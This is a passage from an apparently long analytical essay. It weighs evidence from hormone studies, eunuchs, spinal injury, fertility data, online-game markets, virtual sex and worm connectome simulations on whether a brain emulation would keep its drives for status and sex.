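In a second task, the men read advertisements for products such as a watch. Each advertisement had three versions, stressing quality, power or status. Testosterone made the men like the products more when the advertisement stressed status (by 0.28 standard deviations), but had no detectable effect with the other versions. Nave and colleagues define status as respect and admiration, which is close to prestige, and power as control over valuable resources, which they link with dominance. If the result is right, testosterone increased the wish for prestige but not the wish for dominance, contrary to its popular reputation.

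It may not be right, because both effects only just reached statistical significance and nobody in the experiment bought anything. *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference* (Wu, Zilioli and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a similar experiment with cars. Testosterone made no overall difference to how much men said they would pay for a Porsche compared with a cheap Chinese car, or to how quickly they associated the expensive cars with pleasant words. However, with only 64 men, the experiment had roughly one chance in ten of detecting an effect as small as the one for clothing brands, so its null result barely counts against the later finding.

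A bigger difficulty is that both experiments added testosterone to men who already had a normal supply, while an emulation might have none. The best evidence on living without it comes from castrated men who served in emperors' palaces, some of whom ran the government.

According to Big Think, some men in imperial China chose castration to become high-ranking officials. The theory was that a man who couldn't have sons would not be tempted to seize power and found a dynasty. This is an early form of the vanishing argument, and it did not hold up well. Wei Zhongxian, who was castrated as an adult, dominated the Ming court in the 1620s and had rivals tortured to death. Officials built temples in his honour while he was still alive. The eunuch Narses was probably in his seventies when he led the Byzantine army that won back Italy in the sixth century.

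We can't judge from famous eunuchs how ambitious the average eunuch was, because historians write about the ones who commanded armies and ignore the thousands who swept floors. A man who gave up his testicles for a career was also presumably ambitious already, and in a murderous court he might have wanted power mainly to stay alive. But Wei's example is enough to refute the claim that ambition needs testicles. Somebody who was ambitious before castration could remain extremely ambitious afterwards, and an emulation of Marta would also start out with the ambition of a grown woman.

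### Desire after a spinal injury

Unlike castration, a spinal cord injury leaves the glands that make sex hormones in place, but it can cut the nerves that carry sensation from the genitals to the brain. If sexual desire depended mainly on feeling the body, people with this kind of injury should lose most of it.

Most people with spinal injuries do not report less sexual desire. SCIRE Project's *Table 28b. Sexual Satisfaction* (2026), part of a review of research on spinal injury, includes a survey of 248 injured people in Latin America, 171 of them women. About 47 per cent said that their desire had stayed the same, 34 per cent that it had fallen, and 19 per cent that it had risen. In a Brazilian survey of 295 men, 74.5 per cent couldn't reach orgasm and 71 per cent couldn't get an erection, but only 28.8 per cent reported less desire. At least 45 per cent of the men therefore couldn't reach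 orgasm but did not report less desire.

These men had been injured for a median of 3.6 years. Psychologists' account of extinction predicts that their desire would have faded more after so long without its usual reward. One explanation is that other rewards replaced it. In the Latin American survey, 78 per cent of people had discovered new erogenous zones since their injury. *Improvements in bladder, bowel and sexual outcomes following task-specific locomotor training* cites an online survey in which injured people's main reason for pursuing sex was a need for intimacy, ahead of sexual need.

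Other studies had less positive results. In *Sexual activities, desire, and satisfaction in males pre- and post-spinal cord injury* (1993), 38 men judged that their own desire and their partners' had both decreased. *Sexuality following trauma injury* cites a study in which 96 per cent of injured men with partners were sexually active, but 20 per cent had little or no desire.

Spinal injury is also an imperfect test, because many injuries are incomplete and leave some feeling. Some injured men have low testosterone. In an Italian study of 100 injured men that SCIRE Project summarises, those who were dissatisfied with their lives averaged 266 nanograms per decilitre, against 408 for the others. A spinal injury brings pain, depression and sometimes the end of a marriage, any of which can reduce desire. These complications should make desire look more fragile than it is, so it is striking that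 so many people keep it. However, people who fill in a 60-question survey about sex are probably still interested in it, which biases the results in the other direction.

Partial removal of the penis is a rough test of how losing sensation affects desire, because it leaves the hormones alone. According to *Effects of partial penectomy for penile cancer on sexual function*, desire fell by an average of 14 to 25 per cent in three groups of men who had the surgery, and rose in a fourth. In the group with the largest fall, 26 of 43 men still had high or very high desire most of the time.

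However, *Long-term effects of spinal cord injury on sexual function in men* reports that men who kept genital sensation were more likely to feel sexual tension build up in the body. Still, losing ordinary sensation need not end sexual pleasure. SCIRE Project's *Sexual and Reproductive Health Executive Summary* (2022) notes that laboratory studies have recorded both arousal and orgasm in women with spinal injuries.

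### From patients to emulations

Nearly all of these people grew up with normal hormones, which shaped their brains before birth and again at puberty. This would be a serious problem if we wanted to predict the desires of a digital mind written from scratch. It matters much less for an emulation of Marta, because the scan would copy a brain that hormones had already shaped. Men who lost their testosterone at 50 are therefore a better guide to her copy than singers castrated at nine.

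An emulation could, however, lose more than any patient has. The adrenal glands keep making some sex hormones after castration, and the men on placebo gel still had 44 nanograms of testosterone per decilitre. A careless builder could set an emulation's level to zero. People with spinal injuries can still feel a kiss, and those with new erogenous zones evidently feel much more, but an emulation without a body would have no skin. Hardly any of the evidence concerns people who have lost both hormones and sensation. The effects of the two losses might simply add up, or one loss might matter much more once the other had happened.

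In another way, the patients probably make the prospects look too bleak. A man on cancer treatment is ill and may be frightened, and a woman with a broken neck has to organise sex around carers and catheters. Marta's emulation would not have these problems, though it would have worries of its own.

A male emulation that lost its sexual desire because it lacked hormones could probably recover it if the hormones were restored, as long as the model still included the neurons and their receptors. Finkelstein and colleagues used a gel to control their volunteers' testosterone, much as whoever sets the variables in an emulation's model would control its testosterone. Men in the smaller hormone experiment regained their old sexual function within weeks of getting the hormone back.

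As far as anyone can tell, ambition would need less repair. Extra testosterone has a small effect, if any, on men's taste for status, and castration plainly did not end Wei's ambition. But the experiments on status goods enrolled only men, and the Chinese civil service employed only men. The prediction that Marta would still want to win without her hormones therefore rests more on the general argument about cues than on any measurement of women.

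Marta's sexual desire would be harder to set correctly. The right level of testosterone differed widely from man to man, so an average from other people could leave a copy with noticeably more or less desire than the original. Marta is 42, and her oestradiol and progesterone rise and fall every month. A blood test on the day of the scan would measure only one point in that cycle, so the builders would need at least several weeks of measurements to copy the rest.

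## Status and sex in rich, low-fertility societies

Castrated men and people with spinal injuries lose some of the hormones or nerve signals involved in sexual desire, while their circumstances stay much the same. In rich countries, nearly everyone's hormones and nerves still work, but their circumstances have changed. Few of them will ever go hungry for long, and since the 1960s reliable contraception has let them have sex without having children. If drives fade when they stop serving a need, they should have begun to fade in these countries.

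Birth rates in these countries are below the 2.1 or so children per woman that a population needs to replace itself. In the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich*, the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft gives rates of about 1.67 for the United States in 2022, and 1.58 for Germany and 1.39 for Japan in 2023. But a low birth rate doesn't mean that people want sex or status any less, since wanting these things is different from wanting babies.

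### What rank used to bring

We should check that the desire for status had a function before asking whether the desire has outlived that function. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies. Each result compared a measure of men's status, such as strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, with a measure of reproductive success, such as the number of wives or surviving children.

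The average correlation between a man's rank and his reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Rank therefore accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in reproductive success (0.19 squared is about 0.04). Even an advantage this small can shape a drive if it lasts for thousands of generations. The correlation was 0.18 for both foragers and farmers who ploughed, so it doesn't seem to depend on owning land.

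The correlation between male rank and mating success was far higher among other primates, at 0.80. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human average also includes outcomes such as child survival, which rank affects less. But the human correlation was only about 0.20 even for mating success alone in societies where men could have several wives.

These studies covered only men, so they don't show how rank affected women like Marta's ancestors. They also describe living or recent societies, which may differ from the ones in which the drive evolved.

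### Rank and children in rich countries

Over the twentieth century, people with higher incomes in most rich countries came to have fewer children than poorer people. A common explanation is that raising children takes time, and an hour away from work costs a high earner more. In some countries the pattern has since reversed, though the trends differ for men and women.

Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the incomes of Swedish men and women over their working lives. In the 1940, 1950 and 1960 birth cohorts alike, richer men had more children. Men in the lowest income brackets averaged fewer than 1.5, and men in the higher brackets well over 2. Richer women had fewer children in the 1940 cohort but more by the 1960 cohort. Part of this change reflects Sweden's generous payments to parents. In *Income and fertility*, Kolk reports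 that when wages alone are counted, the link between income and number of children turns positive for women only among those born in the 1970s.

Van Wijk (2024), in *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility*, linked Dutch people's incomes to births two years later, controlling for age, education and several other differences. In 2008, men in the top fifth of incomes were 1.64 times as likely to have a child that year as men in the bottom fifth, and by 2022 they were 1.89 times as likely. For women, the ratio rose from 1.41 to 1.61. The increase came entirely from first children. By 2022, men in the top fifth were 3.11 times as likely as men in the bottom fifth to have a first child, and for women the ratio was 2.44.

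In the United States, men with higher incomes still have more children and women with higher incomes still have fewer. Much of the men's advantage comes from marriage. The link between men's income and marriage is stronger in Japan. Hopcroft cites a study of men aged 25 to 34 in Tokyo in 2003, in which 85 per cent of those with the lowest incomes were unmarried, compared with 35 per cent of those with the highest.

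Men in rich countries are a poor test of whether status-seeking survives the loss of its reproductive function, because for many of them status still leads to more children. Women are a better test, because for decades those who gained status could expect fewer children than those who didn't. In Sweden, women's incomes still grew much faster than men's. If ambition faded whenever it stopped producing offspring, women should have been losing interest in careers.

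This is suggestive, but women may have wanted a salary for the food and independence it buys rather than for status. Children also interrupt their mothers' careers, so high earners would be less likely to be mothers even if ambition had no effect on births. To find out whether people still want status itself, we need more direct evidence of what they want.

### Do people want status for its own sake?

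The most thorough case that they do comes from Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, which is what the first section called prestige. To count as fundamental, they say, a motive has to meet four criteria:

1. Satisfying it affects people's health and happiness in the long run, beyond a passing good mood.
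2. It produces many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
3. People want its object for its own sake, rather than as a means of satisfying another motive.
4. It appears across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

For the first criterion, the paper cites studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, in which a person whose status was one standard deviation higher was on average about 0.45 standard deviations happier. A study that followed business students into their first jobs found that their happiness rose and fell with their status. For the fourth criterion, the paper cites a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which people who felt respected were happier in every region.

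Whether people want status for its own sake matters here, because if they wanted it only to get food and safety, abundance should weaken the desire. Some psychologists suspect that people seek status only because they want others to like them. Anderson and colleagues respond that respect predicts happiness even after controlling for how accepted people feel.

That answers one rival explanation well but does not rule out others. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that high-status people get better access to scarce resources and more influence over joint decisions. A sceptic could accept all their evidence and conclude that people seek status because it still brings these benefits, even in Sweden. The 123-country survey provides little evidence about the desire to come first, because it measured whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something, and everyone in a society could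 answer yes.

Having status is also different from striving for it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that seeing one's own status as high was good for psychological health, while aspiring to high status was not. Marta might feel wonderful after a win and still be worse off for needing one. Because Anderson and colleagues leave out dominance, their review provides no evidence that people have a basic need to intimidate each other.

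### Rank against purchasing power

Income lets researchers separate the wish to be ahead from the wish for more things. Critics of the status hypothesis point out that richer people in a country are only slightly happier than poorer ones. Anderson and colleagues reply that a national comparison is the wrong test, because people compare themselves with those nearby. Studies of Danish neighbourhoods and of English areas with about 5,000 people found that those who earned more than their neighbours were more satisfied. (Envy may not be the whole explanation, since rich neighbours can also drive up rents.)

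In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two hypothetical worlds. Prices, including rents, were the same in both. In the first world they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they could buy half as much but would be richer than everyone else. Respondents cared much less about having more holiday time than others.

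Carlsson and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a representative sample of Swedes, who cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure compared. In Costa Rica, Alpizar and colleagues found that relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, so the line between positional goods and others may differ from place to place.

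Nobody in these surveys had to give up any money, and people at a school of public health probably have enough not to worry much about $50,000. Still, people who cared only about what money buys would all choose the second world. Many respondents didn't, which is fairly good evidence that the desire for rank has survived in places where almost everyone has enough to eat. This also weakens the hope that abundance would rid an emulation of ambition.

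### Less sex, but perhaps as much desire

Sex looks like a better case for the view that drives fade, because people in several rich countries are having less of it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Sex Recession* reports that in 1990, 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 told the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, that they had sex at least weekly. The same think tank's *Adults Are Having Less Sex Than Ever* puts the share at 37 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from just over a thousand people, so it could easily be off by three points, but not by enough to explain an eighteen-point drop. Among adults under 30, 24 per cent had had no sex in the past year, twice the 2010 share according to *Is Therapy to Blame for the Sex Recession?*

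Young people are having less sex partly because they have fewer opportunities. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 living with a partner fell from 42 to 32 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Time spent socialising fell from 12.8 hours a week in 2010 to just over 5 in 2024. But sex has also become less frequent among young people who have a partner. The Post Millennial's *Americans have way less sex than ever before* reports that 83 per cent of married people under 30 had weekly sex from 1996 to 2008, compared with 75 per cent from 2010 to 2024. They might want sex less, or they might be tired, busy or distracted by their phones.

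These figures don't measure desire, but British researchers asked about both sexual activity and desire in three national surveys that included more than 34,000 people aged 16 to 44. Sexual activity fell between 2001 and 2012, most of all among people over 25 and those living with a partner, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Declines in sexual frequency seen among over 25s and married couples* (2019). Yet ITV's *Fewer than half of Britons having sex at least once a week* (2019) reports that the proportion who wanted more sex was rising.

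The British result suggests that people's sexual activity fell faster than their desire, which is hard to explain if fading desire was the main cause of the decline. It doesn't show that desire grew or even stayed the same. A man might want sex six times a month and have it six times, then ten years later want it five times and have it three. He would now tell the survey that he would like more sex, although his desire has fallen.

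More recent British figures may not settle the matter. Interviewers carried out the fourth survey between 2022 and 2024 (Light and Sadler, 2026, *Collecting national sexual health data in the post COVID-19 pandemic era*). Only 25 per cent of the people they approached took part, compared with 58 per cent a decade earlier (i-Base, *Latest NATSAL survey reports low engagement with sexual health clinics*). If people who like sex are more willing to answer questions about it, comparisons with the earlier surveys could be misleading.

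The timing is also wrong for abundance to be the cause. Most people in Britain and the United States had enough food and access to the contraceptive pill well before 1990, but the American figures began to drop only around 2000 and the British ones some time after 2001. If sexual desire faded once people were fed and sex no longer led to babies, the drop should have begun thirty years earlier. Later changes, such as smartphones or the collapse in time spent with friends, fit the dates better.

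### Do people mistake wealth for rank?

Robin Hanson thinks abundance has made people seek status more. In his Overcoming Bias post *Is Status-Seeking A Context-Neglecting-Value?*, he suggests that the desire for status, like sexual desire, responds to cues and ignores much of what people know about their situation, so rich people feel that they rank high even when everyone around them is just as rich.

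Hanson and another economist, Bill Dickens, have used this idea on Overcoming Bias to explain low birth rates. In farming societies, a few men at the top could father a great many children. A woman who became the official wife of such a man might have a son who inherited his position and gave her many grandchildren. To marry that well, she had to spend years acquiring accomplishments and good taste, which left less time for raising children. Delaying children was worthwhile only for women with good prospects. Hanson and Dickens propose that women evolved to judge their prospects unconsciously by their own wealth and health, without allowing for the average in their society, because that average barely changed for most of history. Today almost any woman in a rich country lives better than an ancient queen, so by the old rule nearly all of them should delay having children.

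On this theory, men make the same mistake, but delaying reduces their number of children less because they can become fathers later in life. The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in *Bill and Robin's Not So Excellent Hypothesis* on Bet On It, that men should then want more children than women do, and that the gap should grow with wealth. He says that in international surveys, men and women want about the same number. This is perhaps only weak evidence against the theory, since a woman can sincerely want three children and keep putting off the first.

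Hanania takes the idea more seriously in *The Kings and Queens Theory of Fertility*, and Hanson quotes his findings in *Honing Fertility Fall Theories* on Overcoming Bias. Hanania finds that wealth and fertility have a weak negative relationship at first, then a strong one up to somewhere between $5,000 and $10,000, and then none. We would expect this pattern if nearly everyone past that point already felt like a potential queen. But real kings had lots of children, so the theory works only if people limit their families when they are close to the throne and stop limiting them once they are on it. Hanania finds this ad hoc, because people would have to judge whether they are close to the throne by absolute wealth and whether they are on it by relative status. Hanson answers that people may have tracked separate signs of who was actually royal.

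A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why relative wealth matters so much to people's happiness if their brains mistake absolute wealth for rank. This looks like a more serious problem. Half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose to give up $50,000 to be ahead of others, which they probably wouldn't have done if $100,000 was enough to make them feel ahead. Hanson could say that mood and the timing of children depend on different mechanisms, but he would need evidence for the mechanism that affects when people have children.

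The Swedish and Dutch figures are also hard for his theory to explain. The poorest people in those countries should feel least like royalty and be the least inclined to delay having children, yet they are the least likely to become parents. If even they feel rich enough to wait, the theory predicts no difference between rich and poor, and something else, such as the cost of housing and childcare, has to explain the gap.

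Low birth rates also have simpler explanations. Education uses up fertile years, and contraception prevents unplanned pregnancies. *Downside of Fertility* attributes the declines from the 1970s to the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy and to a mismatch between what men and women want. Hanson has since suggested an alternative, that people copy the small families of the successful.

A weaker version of his idea has better support. Status competition could reduce births without anyone misjudging their rank. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) explore the possibility that parents compare their children with other people's, which could lead them to spend more on each child and have fewer. Hedrih (2023), in *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later*, describes research in which activating people's desire for status made them favour later marriage and fewer children. People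 who favour fewer children in a study may not go on to have fewer, but if the effect is real, people will have fewer children to gain status, which would be very odd if the desire for status lasted only as long as it served reproduction.

If Hanson's stronger claim is right, Marta's emulation might become more ambitious after getting its free simulated palace, because the palace would feel like proof that it was close to the top in status.

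### Too few generations for selection

Genetic selection has had little time to change status-seeking or sexual desire since food became plentiful and contraception reliable. We can estimate the change with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the change in a trait's average over one generation, h² is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through their genes, and S is how far the average among parents, weighted by their number of children, differs from the population average.

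Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with weaker sexual desire now have slightly more children, so that S is 0.05 standard deviations, and that h² is 0.4. The average strength of desire would fall by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, or 0.06 after three. A random great-grandchild would then have weaker desire than a random person from the first generation about 52 times in 100, and a survey of a thousand people could not reliably detect the difference. Selection on ambition may be slower still in the United States, where men with higher incomes have more children but women with higher incomes have fewer. Genes that raise ambition in both sexes would therefore be selected for in men and against in women.

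Nick Bostrom calls this sort of lag an evolutionary disequilibrium. Because of it, we can learn from rich countries what happens to old drives in a new environment, but almost nothing about what happens when carriers of some drives multiply faster than others. Even the environment is only partly new, since people in rich countries still have bodies, bosses and rivals.

In its first years, an emulation of Marta would have inherited drives and unfamiliar surroundings, much like people in these countries, so their experience is a reasonable guide to it. Their experience is a much worse guide to a large population of copies, because humans have been through only between two and three generations since the pill arrived, while the sexless emulations in the earlier made-up example had fifty rounds of copying to take over.

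## Status goods and sex in online worlds

Suppose the designer of an online world with 1,000 residents creates a marble palace. Copying it takes almost no computing power, so every resident can own one within hours. If the designer then holds a contest for the best-decorated palace, only one resident can come first, however fast the computer running the world is.

The designer could instead hold 1,000 contests, for the best staircase, the best curtains and so on, until everyone had won something. This might please many people, but residents could compare the contests, and someone who had beaten 899 others would probably think little of someone who had beaten one. To make everyone feel first, the designer would have to stop residents from finding out how the others had done.

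Online worlds are the closest existing match to an emulation's surroundings. Copying objects takes almost no resources, and people choose their own bodies, called avatars, which they control on a screen or through a virtual-reality headset. People in rich countries still need a salary to pay for housing, but their avatars don't need shelter to survive. If competition for status came only from material need, it should be rare in these worlds.

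### Making copies scarce

Designers often create scarcity on purpose by selling limited editions, publishing rankings, and making some items available only by rare luck. In Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game from the American company Valve, players can pay to open loot boxes containing random skins, which change how a weapon looks but not how well it works. Valve could give every player the same rare knife at practically no cost, but *CSTrader* (2026), a paper on trading in these items, puts the overall chance of getting a knife or a pair of gloves from a box at roughly 0.26 per cent. On average, a player would have to open about 385 boxes to get one. Each box needs a key, which costs $2.49 according to Insider Gaming, so the keys alone would come to about $960.

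Valve makes money from this arrangement, so its existence doesn't show that players want it. The prices people pay are better evidence. *Toward Blockchain-based Fashion Wearables in the Metaverse* (2023) analyses sales of clothing for avatars in Decentraland, a virtual world that records who owns each item on a blockchain. Items sold for more when the maker allowed fewer copies, with an elasticity of −0.389, so an edition one tenth as large sold for about 2.4 times as much per copy (10 to the power 0.389). One-of-a-kind items sold for about 57 per cent more than this formula would predict.

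However, rare things would cost more even if nobody cared about rarity. To sell a thousand copies of a hat, the maker has to set a price that the thousandth-keenest buyer will accept, but if only ten exist, the price can be whatever the tenth-keenest will pay. This makes it hard to tell why the Howl, a Counter-Strike skin, became more expensive after Valve stopped distributing it in 2014 because of a copyright dispute. Distractify's *Billions of Dollars in Virtual Guns* reports that its price jumped from about €45 to more than €170. Some buyers may have wanted it because few others could have it, or they may have just liked the picture and had fewer copies to bid for.

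Tampere University describes a survey of people who bought skins in an earlier version of Counter-Strike. It found that the clearest attraction was a skin's value or rarity, because it serves as a sort of status symbol. This is fairly good evidence that some players want scarcity itself, but the survey covered only buyers, and the average player may be happy without a skin.

### An early economy in Norrath

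EverQuest, an online fantasy game set in a world called Norrath, opened in March 1999. In *Virtual Worlds*, the economist Castronova (2001) treated Norrath as a country and measured its economy. About 12,000 people called Norrath their permanent home, and some 60,000 were present at any given time.

Players traded Norrath's currency for real money, at about one US cent per unit, so Castronova could express their earnings in dollars. They earned about $3.42 an hour, or roughly 320 units of the currency. Output per person was between Russia's and Bulgaria's. Norrath was extremely unequal, yet many people found life there attractive.

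Castronova also surveyed players. Joho the Blog's *[DG] Edward Castronova* (2003), a report of his talk, says that 3,619 people answered, and that they played for an average of 4.5 hours a day. A fifth said they lived in Norrath and only visited the real world. The keenest players were probably the most likely to answer, so these figures may exaggerate how attached the average player was.

Norrath shows that people will choose to spend their evenings in a very unequal world, even when they don't need to earn anything there to stay alive. But they may have come for the monsters or the company and tolerated the inequality. A game in which everyone began with the best sword might also be dull for a reason unrelated to rank, because players would have less to work towards.

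### When Valve made knives easier to get

On 22 October 2025, Valve changed the supply of two status goods, knives and gloves, without changing the items themselves. Players could previously get them only from loot boxes or from other players. An update let players exchange five skins from the second-rarest tier, called Covert, for one knife or pair of gloves.

Prices of the two tiers moved in opposite directions. Hypebeast's *$2 Billion USD Wiped From ‘Counter-Strike 2’ Market Due to Game Update* (2025) reports that a standard Flip Knife fell from just under $600 to about $275, while a Covert pistol skin called the Wasteland Rebel rose from about $12 to over $85. The rise makes sense because five skins at $12 had cost $60, and players could now turn five Covert skins into an item worth hundreds of dollars. We would expect players to buy Covert skins until five of them cost about as much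 as the average knife or pair of gloves they could produce.

The total value of the market also fell. D'Anastasio (2025), in *Market for ‘Counter-Strike’ Items Falls $1.75 Billion Overnight*, reported a 25 per cent drop on the first night, using data from the company Pricempire. Hypebeast, also using Pricempire data, put the total at just over $6 billion a week before the update and just under $4 billion afterwards.

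It's harder to say what has happened since. In late 2026, Protos' *CS2 item market cap falls by almost half in a year* (2026) gave estimates of $3.9 billion and $4.6 billion from two trackers, but its peak of $8.7 to $10.4 billion for October 2025 doesn't match the earlier reports. Steam Dashboard's *CS2 Skin Market Statistics* (2026) warns that trackers use different methods and that their totals are not comparable. Valve has also released more rare items since the update, and fewer people are playing. The prices from the days around the update are therefore the best evidence of its effect.

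A Flip Knife lost more than half its price between Wednesday and Thursday because far more people could now get one. Its appearance did not change, so someone who only enjoyed looking at it should have been pleased, or at least indifferent.

### Status value and speculation

Many owners did care, but that may have been because they had lost money. According to D'Anastasio, investors nervous about shares and cryptocurrencies had spent the previous year buying Counter-Strike items at a record rate. One 20-year-old in London owned a million dollars' worth and lost $270,000 in less than a day. The Young Reporter also describes players who had collected the rarest skins to resell or rent out. Someone who buys a knife as an investment may not care whether anyone admires it.

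In *An investigation on the pricing of virtual items & digital commodities*, Taylor argues that skins may be more like commodities than ordinary consumer goods. She found that a skin's observable attributes predicted its price poorly, while past prices predicted it extremely well. This is weaker evidence of speculation than it seems, because if collectors had been paying for prestige all along, past prices would already include its value to them and would still predict current prices well.

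Speculation also usually depends on somebody wanting the thing for another reason. Investors have often sold worthless assets to each other for quite a while, but the trade in knives probably began with players who wanted to be seen with one. Tampere University's survey of skin buyers, *Colorful pixels for 150,000 €*, offers some support for this. It found that buying was much more common than trading or selling, and we would expect more selling if most buyers had been speculators. But players also found it hard to sell at a good price, and the survey came before the recent rush of investors.

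Gambling is a third motive. New York's attorney general sued Valve in February 2026, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. The attorney general also alleges that young users hope to win an item that will "enhance their status" in the game, according to PC Gamer's *New York sues Valve for 'letting children and adults illegally gamble'* (2026). A teenager who keeps opening loot boxes might want admiration, money or the thrill of opening them.

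To isolate the desire for status, we would want a good that is scarce and visible but has no resale value. Rented skins don't quite work. Players can rent all the ordinary skins in a box for a week for the price of a key, and Swap.gg notes that they cannot sell or trade them. That removes the speculation, but anyone with $2.49 can rent the same skins, so it removes most of the exclusivity too. (Valve doesn't rent out knives or gloves.)

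A place on a leaderboard is a clearer example of a status good than a skin (a cosmetic item in a game), because it stays scarce however many computers the company buys and a player can't list it on the skin market. People work very hard for such places in many games, though some hope for prize money or just like getting better. Skin buyers, unlike the people in the surveys about relative income, spend real money. We can't tell from the price how much of the $600 paid for a knife skin was for status, but it would be surprising if none of it was.

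### Sex that users built themselves

Second Life is an online world with no levels to climb and no monsters to kill, and its residents make most of what is in it. *Sex as Game* points out that residents, not the designers, introduced sex there, through explicit text chat, talk and animated avatars. Some of what they came up with is impossible offline. Sex in Second Life is therefore better evidence of what people want than the rarity of knives, which a company arranged.

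Sex is common in virtual worlds. *Virtual Worlds Survey Report* presents a 2012 survey by Celia Pearce and colleagues of people who used non-game social worlds. According to Boing Boing's *Most users of online worlds do sex stuff* (2015), 59 per cent of respondents had engaged in sexual activity in a virtual world, and 11 per cent had bought or sold sex there. Two thirds had dated somebody in a virtual world, and a quarter had later dated an online partner in real life.

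People pay for sex in online worlds even though anyone can look at a beautiful avatar for free. They are presumably paying for another person's time and attention, which a designer can't copy. So digital abundance may not fully satisfy sexual desire, at least for people who want a partner with a mind of their own.

People who go to Second Life for sex or romance tend to be older, better educated and less religious than internet users in general. Korolov (2015) reports a blogger's survey of 267 residents in which two thirds found virtual sex less fun than offline sex, yet three quarters wished their offline sex were more like it. Korolov suggests this is because virtual sex happens more often and people experiment more with partners and kinks.

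Other users were evenly split. In research from Loyola Marymount University, 43 per cent were more satisfied with their sexuality in Second Life and 42 per cent preferred real life. Only 19 per cent had met their online partner in person. Both surveys covered existing Second Life users, so they probably missed people who had tried virtual sex once, disliked it and left.

Virtual-reality headsets bring users closer to having another body. A 2021 survey described by grape Japan collected 1,197 responses from people who socialise in virtual reality. About 40 per cent had fallen in love there, and about 30 per cent had had a romantic partner. Among long-time users, both figures exceeded 76 per cent. Spending time in virtual reality may lead to romance, or people who find a partner there may keep returning because of it.

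More than half of the respondents said that personality attracted them most, ahead of looks and voice. About three quarters said that a partner's biological sex was not essential. An avatar is poor evidence of its owner's sex anyway, since VIVERSE's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2024 Metaverse Identity Survey* reports that feminine avatars are a common choice for both men and women. This fits the idea that attraction responds to cues, because people can supply many of those cues with an avatar picked from a menu. But the question was about love, and people may be more particular about sexual partners.

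Conversation seems to account for much of the appeal of online intimacy. *The Ambivalences of Virtual Love* (Leo-Liu, 2025) distinguishes conversational, embodied and hyperreal forms of intimacy in VRChat, a popular social platform. An emulation with only a text channel could have the conversational kind, but it would need at least a simulated body for the embodied kind.

Virtual sex might also complicate the evidence that people in rich countries are having less sex. Takahashi's *The situation of virtual sex among young users in VRChat* discusses the practice in the context of a reported decline in sexual interest and activity among young Japanese people. Some of their desire could have moved to virtual worlds, which ordinary surveys don't ask about. But VRChat users are a small and unusual group, so they can't explain much of a national trend.

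### The people wearing the headsets

The weakness in all this evidence is that every player has a living body. The person controlling an avatar still has hormones and skin, and may well be touching their own body during sex scenes. We therefore can't learn from sex in Second Life whether desire would continue if that person lost their hormones and physical sensation.

The evidence about status has the same problem in a milder form. Nobody needs a golden knife to survive in Counter-Strike, so competition for status can arise without material need inside the game. But the competitors all have brains that receive signals from a body, so we can't infer from their behaviour that a mind without a body would compete. That prediction has to be based on the argument about cues and on cases like the eunuch Wei's.

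Players' offline lives also affect what they do online. A player can sell a $600 virtual knife to pay for groceries, and a boy who owns one can show it to his friends at school. Boing Boing reports that 46 per cent of users of virtual worlds make some money from their creations. Some of what looks like competition for rank is therefore work done for money.

Finally, players choose to be in online worlds. People who find the ranking tiresome can quit, so those who remain are likely to enjoy competing more than most. An emulation might have nowhere else to go. Marta has never played an online game and would find it strange to pay $600 for a picture of a knife. Her emulation wouldn't start wanting one just because it lived on a computer. It would be much more likely to want to know which other residents were lawyers and how many cases they had won.

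## Worm, fly and mouse brains: what a copy would have to contain

Gamers, cancer patients and Swedish taxpayers all have complete living brains, but Marta's emulation would have only what its builders recorded from her brain and put into the model. Nobody knows everything a human drive depends on, but researchers have mapped some much smaller brains, simulated parts of them, and learned what goes wrong when a model leaves something out.

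Most of this work starts from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm about a millimetre long.

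### Signals missing from the worm's wiring map

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 2,300 synaptic connections between them. John White and his collaborators mapped the whole system in the 1980s, but nobody has copied the worm yet, which suggests that copying an animal takes more than a wiring map.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals that travel through it. They engineered worms so that a flash of light would activate a single neuron and a fluorescent protein would show which other neurons responded. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms, covering 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. Then they built a simulation from the connectome and activated the same neurons in it.

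The simulation matched the living worms poorly. Neuron pairs predicted to have strong responses did tend to have stronger ones, but some neurons responded even though, based on the wiring, almost no signal should have reached them. Across all pairs, R² was below zero (1 is a perfect prediction), so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. A connectome often doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, so the researchers had a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor.

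Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, short fragments of protein that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any neuron with a suitable receptor. A neuron called RID has very few outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron it has no direct connection to. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these responses shrank or disappeared.

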